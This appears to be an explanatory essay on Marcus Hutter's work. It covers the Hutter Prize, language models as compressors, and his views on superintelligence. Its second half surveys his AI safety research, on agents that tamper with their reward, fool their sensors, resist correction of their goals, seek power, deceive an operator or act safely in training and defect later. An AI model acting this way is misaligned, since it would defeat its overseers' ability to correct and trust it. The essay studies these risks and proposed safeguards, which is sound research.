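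Compression of enwik9 has improved steadily, by 5% in five years, in line with Hutter's forecast of at most 1% a year. He thinks a program that compressed enwik9 better than a human could would outperform humans in human environments, and that most people would call that AGI. From Claude Shannon's estimates that English contains 0.6 to 1.3 bits of information per character, he concludes that people might compress the file to 75 megabytes. The upper estimate would give about 163 megabytes. The current record holder, fx2-cmix, reaches 0.89 bits per character, already well inside the human range, yet it is a program for compressing one file. Because the range is so wide and the file contains so much markup, it would be hard to tell when a program had compressed it better than a human could.

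### What happened when language models tried

Delétang and colleagues, Hutter among them, tested the idea on large language models. These models suit the test because training them to predict the next piece of text minimises the same quantity that sets the length of an arithmetic code. The researchers used already trained models, including Llama 2 and DeepMind's Chinchilla, to compress a gigabyte each of Wikipedia text, greyscale image patches and recorded speech. The models processed the data in separate 2,048-byte pieces. The figures below show compressed size as a percentage of the original, and those for ordinary compressors come from whole files.

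| Compressor | Wikipedia | Wikipedia, model size counted | Images | Speech |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| gzip | 32.3% | 32.3% | 70.7% | 36.4% |
| LZMA2 | 23.0% | 23.0% | 57.9% | 29.9% |
| Small network, 3.2 million weights | 17.0% | 17.7% | 215.8% | 228.2% |
| Llama 2, 7 billion weights | 8.9% | 1,408.9% | 53.4% | 23.1% |
| Chinchilla, 70 billion weights | 8.3% | 14,008.3% | 48.0% | 21.0% |

Chinchilla compressed images to a smaller size than PNG did (58.5% of the original) and speech to a smaller size than FLAC did (30.3%), though both formats were designed for those purposes. The abstract reports even better results for Chinchilla, 43.4% and 16.4%, than the paper's own table does. The small network, trained only on Wikipedia text, more than doubled the size of the images and the speech.

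Chinchilla's 70 billion weights take up 140 gigabytes at two bytes each, so counting them makes the "compressed" Wikipedia 140 times as large as the original. The 8.3% figure is also somewhat suspect, because Wikipedia was part of Chinchilla's training data and the model may have memorised passages, which Hutter's rules guard against.

Later work narrows the finding about other kinds of data. *Benchmarking Language Modeling for Lossless Compression of Full-Fidelity Audio* (2026) reports that text-trained models compress nearly all the audio in the study less well than FLAC does. On one set of wildlife recordings, FLAC shrank the files about sixfold and the language model about fourfold. The evidence for text is better. *tufazip* (He, 2026) cites a 2024 study by Huang and colleagues in which the models that compressed text best also tended to score best on standard AI tests. That supports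 Hutter's premise that compression tracks ability, at least among language models, though his contest excludes these models.

### Is one gigabyte the wrong test?

*Towards a Better Hutter Prize*, a 2026 essay on gwern.net, accepts the theory behind the prize but criticises the contest itself. Modern AI has improved through huge models and datasets and specialised chips, none of which the prize allows. According to the essay, the contest has had almost no visible influence on mainstream AI in twenty years, and the winning programs rely more on painstaking low-level optimisation than on the research behind language models. The contest's most lasting contribution may be its test files, which other researchers use as benchmarks.

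The essay calculates how much text a large model must compress before the savings offset its own size. A model that is one terabyte larger and saves 0.01 bits (0.00125 bytes) per byte of text offsets its extra size after 800 terabytes. The assumed saving is very small, though. Chinchilla's output was smaller than the prize record by about 2.8% of the original file. At that rate, its 140 gigabytes would be offset after about 5 terabytes of text, if both programs did as well on new text as on enwik9. That is still 5,000 times the size of enwik9.

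The proposed replacement would test how well programs predict future edits to Wikipedia. Contestants would train on whatever they liked and then submit a frozen program. The organisers would run it on the following month's or year's edits, which it couldn't have memorised because they hadn't been written yet. Every program would have the same computing limit. Each would also receive the current champion's predictions and score only for improving on them, so a larger model that merely reproduced them would score nothing. If the champion gave the correct next word a probability of 1/4 and the new program gave it 1/2, the new program would gain one bit.

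This would test something closer to knowledge of the world, such as which facts will soon be out of date. It would also cost more to run, and the organisers would have to filter out vandalism and edit wars, which requires judgement that a fixed file avoids. Contestants could no longer check a result at home with a free download and a laptop.

Hutter defends the limit on computing power in his FAQ. He argues that more computation improves almost any compressor, and he doesn't want to reward whoever can buy the most of it. He thinks 100 hours are enough to measure an advance in algorithms, and would be thrilled to see a winning method excel at some AI task when given a thousand times the resources. No winning program has yet done so. He also hopes for practical uses such as archiving, which are less likely if the programs are slow. *The Invocation Bottleneck in LLM-Based Lossless Compression*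 (2026) supports his concern about speed. A language model made Wikipedia text 2.7 times smaller than the standard tool xz did, but decompressed it at 43 kilobytes a second, compared with 107 megabytes a second for xz.

Hutter recommends training the network during compression so that the archive doesn't have to include the trained weights. The program starts with an untrained network, predicts the next piece of text, encodes it, and then adjusts the weights using that piece. The decompressor starts from the same state and makes the same adjustments after each piece it recovers, so it can rebuild the weights as it goes. The drawback is that predictions are poor at the beginning, before the network has learned much.

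This works. A program of this type called nncp led Mahoney's *Large Text Compression Benchmark* in March 2026 with 107,261,318 bytes. The benchmark uses enwik9 without the prize's limits on hardware. In September, tufazip, a program by He, reached 105,388,353 bytes. It has 163 million weights, which would take up 326 megabytes at two bytes each, but it stores only 4.33 megabytes of pretrained starting values and learns the rest as it goes. On Mahoney's count, which omits the compressor, its result is 4.5% smaller than that of fx2-cmix. Downing (2026) reports in *One gigabyte of Wikipedia losslessly compressed to 105.39MB* that it needs two Nvidia B200 GPUs and about a week in each direction, far outside the prize's limits. By then a dozen hybrid programs, which do not rely on a neural network alone, could beat its score. If any of them can run within Hutter's limits, the 2024 record should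 fall by about 5 megabytes.

The size rule therefore does not exclude all neural networks. For a network like tufazip, the obstacles are the time limit and the ban on GPUs, which Hutter could relax without changing the theory behind the contest. He says he will consider doing so if standard PCs come to have hundreds of cores. That would not be enough for the largest language models, because they learn from far more text than enwik9 contains. Hutter concedes in the FAQ that if a program cannot extract enough background knowledge from enwik9, the file is not a representative sample of human knowledge and the contest should move to a larger one. Another tenfold enlargement would give 10 gigabytes, but the file would have to be 500 times larger still before Chinchilla saved enough space to offset the size of its weights.

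## Does Hutter think superintelligence is coming, and can it be made safe?

Hutter thinks machines far more intelligent than people are possible and will probably arrive unless people decide against building them. He takes the dangers seriously and believes mathematics can deal with some of them. With students and colleagues, he has described agents that do not tamper with their reward signal, that defer to a person before trying anything new, or that shut themselves down. But the proofs concern idealised agents, and it is unclear how far they apply to the neural networks that companies train.

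### Reasons to expect it

In the Hutter Prize FAQ, Hutter gives three reasons for thinking that AGI is possible. Physical evidence suggests that the universe, including brains, is computable, so a computer could in principle do whatever a brain does. Computers have also solved harder and harder problems over the past century. He also thinks that every argument against AGI worth refuting has been refuted. He attributes the survival of such arguments partly to fear of change, mysticism and "Carbon chauvinism", which may explain why people hold a view but doesn't refute it. His answer is undated, and progress in AI has since made much of the dispute obsolete. Genewein and colleagues mention AI runs that constructed a blow-up proof for the forced Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow and moved a 500,000-line program to another language in under two weeks.

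He ends the answer with a stronger claim, that the conceptual problem of AGI "is already solved". He means that AIXI solves it, leaving only the problem of computing AIXI. In November 2025, in the abstract of his talk at AIML, he similarly described his theory as reducing the conceptual problems of AI to computational ones. "Solved" is too strong while AIXI's behaviour depends on the choice of universal computer and the theory leaves the agent's own hardware out of the world the agent acts in.

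Hutter has become more open to neural networks. In his reading guide, he tells impatient students who want to build superintelligent machines right away that others have tried for 50 years and failed, "and so will you". On the same page, he concedes that neural networks may be enough and credits transformers, the networks behind today's language models, with bringing AGI closer. The concession must date from 2023 or later, because the passage recommends a textbook from that year.

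*Can Intelligence Explode?* (Hutter, 2012) is his fullest account of what comes after AGI. It replies to an article by the philosopher David Chalmers about the singularity, a hypothetical point at which technological progress becomes infinitely fast. The argument Hutter found most compelling goes back to Solomonoff. Suppose computing speed doubles every two years because of researchers' work. Once AI systems do the research and run on the computers they improve, the first doubling takes two years, the next one year, the next six months, and so on. The sum 2 + 1 + ½ + … is 4, so speed becomes infinite after four years.

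Hutter didn't expect literal infinity, because physics limits how much a piece of matter can compute. He thought today's computers were so far from those limits that the result would still be a reasonable approximation to a singularity. Of the obstacles Chalmers listed, he considered disinclination the most likely to prevent one, "but not very" likely. He allowed that a singularity might already be unavoidable because governments find it so hard to resist market forces, citing climate change as an example.

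The most recent statement with his name on it is *From AGI to ASI*, a DeepMind report from June 2026. He is one of 14 authors, along with Legg and Wyeth, so it is weaker evidence of his personal views than the 2012 article. In the report, AGI means roughly median human ability. ASI must outperform tens of thousands of well-coordinated experts who spend ten years on one problem with 2010 technology, and do so perhaps ten times faster.

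Genewein and colleagues estimate that each year hardware gets 1.5 times better per dollar, spending on it grows 2.5 times, and algorithms become 3 times as efficient. Together these multiply effective computing power by 11.25 a year, which they round down to 10. Ten more years at that rate would multiply it by ten billion. They do not predict that the trend will last, and they call the runaway growth behind the singularity a strong assumption, because such growth usually flattens out in natural systems. But they think AI is unlikely to plateau near human intelligence, at least if you count large groups of AI systems working together.

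In that report, the team uses AIXI as the top of the intelligence scale, so it can discuss the distance between AGI and ASI, two lower points, without setting an exact threshold for either. The team also bases an argument about today's methods on AIXI. Training a huge network to predict text roughly approximates Solomonoff induction, and AIXI combines Solomonoff induction with planning. The team infers that the current approach might reach ASI without meeting a fundamental theoretical barrier, but calls the arguments "neither complete nor conclusive". It also admits that Universal AI theory has not been the main driver of modern AI.

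### What people would see of an intelligence explosion

Hutter's 2012 article is mostly about what "explode" would mean. He imagines a society of software minds, perhaps uploaded from human brains, living in a virtual world, and distinguishes an explosion of speed from one of intelligence. If a computer runs the whole virtual world 1,000 times faster, including the minds in it, a virtual year takes less than nine hours. The inhabitants have the same thoughts in the same order, so the only change they notice is that the physical world outside seems to slow down. For them to become more intelligent, the extra computation would have to go more into their thinking than into their surroundings.

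People outside would not see an intelligence explosion either, or not for long. In one of the two cases Hutter considers, an inward explosion, a fixed amount of matter turns into better and better computers. Outsiders could record events and study them in slow motion, but they would fall further and further behind. The society would also have good reasons to compress its information. Perfectly compressed data look like random noise to anybody without the decompressor, so the most intelligent society possible might look like noise to outsiders.

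In an outward explosion, more and more matter turns into computers of fixed quality. Hutter calls this "a threat to outsiders", whom he expects to lose the competition for resources and flee, until the expansion gets too fast to escape. He thought both kinds of explosion were already under way, since computers were becoming faster and more numerous.

The scenario only partly fits the present. Hutter assumed a society whose members mostly deal with each other, while the AI systems of 2026 write software and proofs that people want. People can therefore observe more than he expected, though they may still be unable to follow how the work was done.

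Whether intelligence has an upper limit is a separate question. The economist Robin Hanson, who had also replied to Chalmers, noted in *Hutter on Singularity* that Hutter was unsure whether anything could be much more intelligent than a human, rather than just faster. Some games do have an upper limit. Two competent adults already play noughts and crosses perfectly, so a superintelligence could do no better against them. The Legg-Hutter measure also has a maximum, which is AIXI's score, but that doesn't determine how much more capable agents can become. If an agent's score is 1 − 1/n, it stays below 1 however large n grows, and whether the step from 0.99 to 0.999 is trivial or enormous depends on what it lets the agent do.

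Hutter predicted that the value of an individual virtual life would drop long before any singularity, with drastic consequences, because virtual minds, like other software, would be easy to copy and modify. If a perfect backup exists, death may mean losing almost nothing. This is plausible as a prediction about how such a society would behave, since people tend to take less care of things they can replace, but it is weaker as a claim about what a life is worth. A backup made in the morning would lack the afternoon's experiences, and the ease of making another copy is little evidence of what existence is worth to the copy that already exists.

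### Tampering with the reward

Hutter's safety research goes back more than a decade. *AGI Safety Literature Review* (Everitt, Lea and Hutter, 2018) collected the work of what was then an emerging field. Hutter summarised his own group's work in the field in a November 2024 talk, "ASI Safety via AIXI". In the abstract, he writes that very intelligent agents would take actions to further their goals, which is a potential hazard unless those goals match human ones. He promises that "all claims are backed up by rigorous math".

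AIXI's only goal is a high reward signal, so the most direct danger is wireheading. An agent that can seize the signal can set it to the maximum and keep it there, and honest work cannot earn more. According to *Principled discussion of ASI safety by Marcus Hutter*, a forum thread with a transcript of the talk, Hutter conjectures that such an agent would still have reason to protect itself and gather resources, because somebody might cut off the signal, so it would not become harmless. He invited PhD students to prove or disprove this. A forum member guessed the opposite, that the agent would alter itself until it needed almost nothing. Hutter's conjecture is more convincing for AIXI, because its total reward depends on future rewards and any remaining chance of losing them is worth reducing.

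In *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Everitt, Hutter and two colleagues looked for ways to remove an agent's incentive to tamper with its reward. Their main remedy is to have the agent judge its plans by its current reward function, even if a plan would change that function. Suppose a robot gets 1 for each diamond it delivers and −1 for each rock. It can deliver 5 diamonds, or it can rewrite the function so that rocks count as 1 and deliver 20 rocks. An ordinary reward maximiser rewrites the function, because 20 is more than 5. The modified agent still counts each rock as −1, so it scores the second plan at −20 and delivers the diamonds.

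This creates a new problem. The same agent may stop its designers from correcting a bad reward function, because the corrected function would lead to behaviour that scores worse under the current one. The agent loses that motive if it also plans as though the function will never change. It can still fool its own sensors, for example by putting a picture of diamonds in front of the camera, so the team proposes basing rewards on the agent's beliefs about the world instead of on raw observations.

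The analysis uses diagrams of which variables influence which. It establishes what an agent has an incentive to do if the diagram describes it correctly, but not whether training produces such an agent. The last remedy also requires the designers to find where the agent's beliefs represent "diamond".

### Agents that prefer death

Some of the programs that AIXI considers stop producing output, for instance because they get stuck in a loop, so its probabilities for the next percept can add up to less than 1. If it gives 0.6 to one percept and 0.3 to the only other, 0.1 is missing. In *Death and Suicide in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, Martin, Everitt and Hutter (2016) interpret the missing part as the probability that the agent dies, meaning that it receives no more percepts and takes no more actions. They prove that an agent of this kind behaves exactly as if death were a state in which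 the reward is always 0.

The sign of the rewards therefore determines whether the agent seeks or avoids death. If an agent has ten steps left and gets a reward of 0.5 at each, living is worth 5 and death 0, so it avoids death. If it gets −0.5 at each step, living is worth −5, so it prefers death. The only difference between the two cases is that 1 has been subtracted from every reward. Such a shift normally makes no difference because every plan loses the same amount, but here death is still worth 0.

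Martin and colleagues suggest using this as a tripwire. An agent with negative rewards would do its work as long as it couldn't end its own existence, since good work keeps its losses small. Once it became capable enough to end its existence, it would do that instead of improving itself further. Unlike other tripwires, this one doesn't rely on a rule that a sufficiently intelligent agent may find a way around.

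The proof covers an agent that already knows how its environment works and has an action that is certain to kill it. AIXI has to learn how its environment works, and it can never learn from its own death. Suppose it gives equal weight to two hypotheses, one with no danger and one in which its present course kills it with a probability of 10% at every step. After it survives 20 steps, the weight of the dangerous hypothesis relative to the safe one has fallen to 0.9²⁰, or about 0.12, so the odds are roughly 8 to 1 in favour of safety, even if the danger is real. This weakens the tripwire, because each failed attempt at suicide makes the method look less deadly than it is.

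Dangers the agent avoids are an exception. If it never jumps off a cliff, it learns nothing about jumping and may keep believing that the fall would kill it.

The team calls the proposal tentative and warns that a suicidal agent is itself a safety risk. If the easiest way to die is to make people switch it off, the agent has a reason to do damage until they do. The tripwire also needs every possible reward to be below 0, because an agent that seizes its reward signal and holds it at 0 is as well off as a dead one. And a developer whose product keeps shutting itself down will be tempted to add 1 to the rewards, which would remove the agent's reason to shut down.

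In December 2025, Wyeth and Hutter questioned this interpretation in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*. They consider it just as natural to read the missing 0.1 as ignorance about what comes next. They study the Choquet integral, a way of calculating expected value under such ignorance. In a case like this, it assigns the missing probability to the worst outcome, which is −1 at every step if rewards are between −1 and 0. An agent that calculated this way would have no reason to seek missing probability, so the tripwire would not work. Whether AIXI is suicidal therefore depends on how its designers choose to treat missing probability, and the original formula includes such a choice, though nobody intended it.

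### Mentors, short episodes and imitation

An agent that explores everything will sooner or later do something irreversible. In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (2020), Cohen and Hutter propose an agent that judges each plan by its worst case. The agent lists its hypotheses from most to least probable until their combined probability reaches a threshold, then assumes that whichever one is worst for the plan is true.

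The levers from the AIXI example show how this works. Lever A gives a reward of 0.1. Lever B gives 1 if the harmless hypothesis is true, but disables both levers for good if the trap hypothesis is true. This time the harmless hypothesis has a weight of 16/17, or 94%, and the trap has 6%. AIXI pulls B. A pessimistic agent with a threshold of 90% does the same, because the harmless hypothesis alone reaches the threshold. With a threshold of 99%, the agent also considers the trap, so its worst case for B is 0 and it stays with A.

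Such an agent could stay with A forever, so from time to time it hands control to a mentor, who may be a human. If the mentor knows the machine and pulls B, the agent sees the payoff, drops the trap from its list and pulls B itself from then on. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least about as well as the mentor, while the probability that it hands over control falls to zero. They also prove that by making the agent pessimistic enough, designers can make the chance that it causes an event that has never happened before as small as they like.

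The method is attractive because the designers do not need to list the disasters they have in mind. However, the proofs assume that the agent's hypotheses include the truth, and anything the mentor has already done counts as a precedent, good or bad. The proofs also do not guarantee that the agent will be much better than its mentor, which is presumably why anyone would want a superintelligence.

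Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020), in *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, limit the agent's ambition instead. A human operator sits with the agent's terminal in a sealed room and gives it rewards. Opening the door ends the episode, and the agent tries to maximize only the current episode's reward. Nothing it causes outside the room can increase that reward before the door opens, so it gains nothing by seeking power there.

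The agent might still believe, wrongly, that outside events affect its reward. The design therefore penalises hypotheses that use a lot of memory, assuming that those which track the outside world need more of it. Under that assumption, the three prove that the agent eventually loses interest in outside power and earns at least as much reward as a human mentor would. The proof's weak point is that it guarantees no protection before then. The agent can also still flatter or deceive the operator inside the room to get a better score. The algorithm is intractable, but Cohen and colleagues hope that its design features will carry over to practical systems.

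In April 2024, Cohen and Hutter gave an informal argument, not a proof, about a simpler kind of system in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*. A program that predicts what a person would do, and then does it, should act roughly as people do, and people very rarely try to wipe out humanity. Cohen and Hutter reply to six counterarguments, most of which involve part of the program taking over the rest for its own ends. Their argument applies to a language model that has only learned to predict human text, but it no longer applies directly once developers train the model further by reinforcement learning, as they do with their leading models.

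### Do the theorems apply to neural networks?

All the agents in these proofs maximise reward, or a modified version of it, because their designers defined them that way. Nobody defines a neural network's goal, because training only rewards some behaviour, and the network may end up pursuing something that merely coincided with reward during training. A commenter on the LessWrong forum essay *The AIXI perspective on AI safety* considers this the main objection to the whole approach. AIXI has whatever goal one writes into it, so the theory explains little about how a trained system acquires its goal.

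The essayist, who admits to a career interest in AIXI, replied that developers reward their models for success across a very wide range of tasks. The essayist expects future models to receive such feedback repeatedly while they work, a situation that looks more and more like AIXI's. A network that pursued some substitute for reward would have to do so without losing reward on any of those tasks, and then go wrong when circumstances changed. The essayist asks why its goals should fail at that point while its abilities survive, since both depend on generalising well. To the extent that networks generalise well, they should come to resemble AIXI.

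That is a reasonable argument for taking AIXI's failures seriously. If capable networks do come to seek reward, wireheading is a practical problem, and it helps that, in the author's words, "it is very hard to deceive oneself that AIXI is friendly". It is a much weaker argument for relying on the safety theorems, because a small difference between AIXI and a real network can break a guarantee even when the two are similar enough to make a danger plausible. The author accepts something close to this, and hopes to transfer only guarantees that survive a fair amount of error. The reply also doesn't rule out that a system might seek reward patiently during training and stop when it saw a chance to do something else.

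Some of the results would transfer more easily than others. The effect of the reward's sign doesn't depend on missing probabilities, since Martin and colleagues proved that an explicit final state with reward 0 has the same effect. An ordinary training setup already contains such a state if an episode can end early with no further reward. *The AIXI perspective on AI safety* suggests approximating short episodes by training on short-term feedback only, and pessimism by using methods that detect unfamiliar inputs, perhaps with several models that can disagree. The remedy for reward tampering is harder to transfer because it needs an agent that compares plans using a reward function its designers can identify, whereas reinforcement learning produces a network whose planning, if there is any, is hidden in its weights.

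AIXI Labs bases its work on the belief that agents trained for a long time by reinforcement learning converge towards some version of AIXI as they become more powerful. Its founders acknowledge that they have yet to make this claim rigorous and do not know how closely, or by what route, the agents would converge. The route matters for safety because people would have to live with the agents at every stage. The essay's author plans to build practical versions of some of these methods, which would be a more direct test than another theorem.
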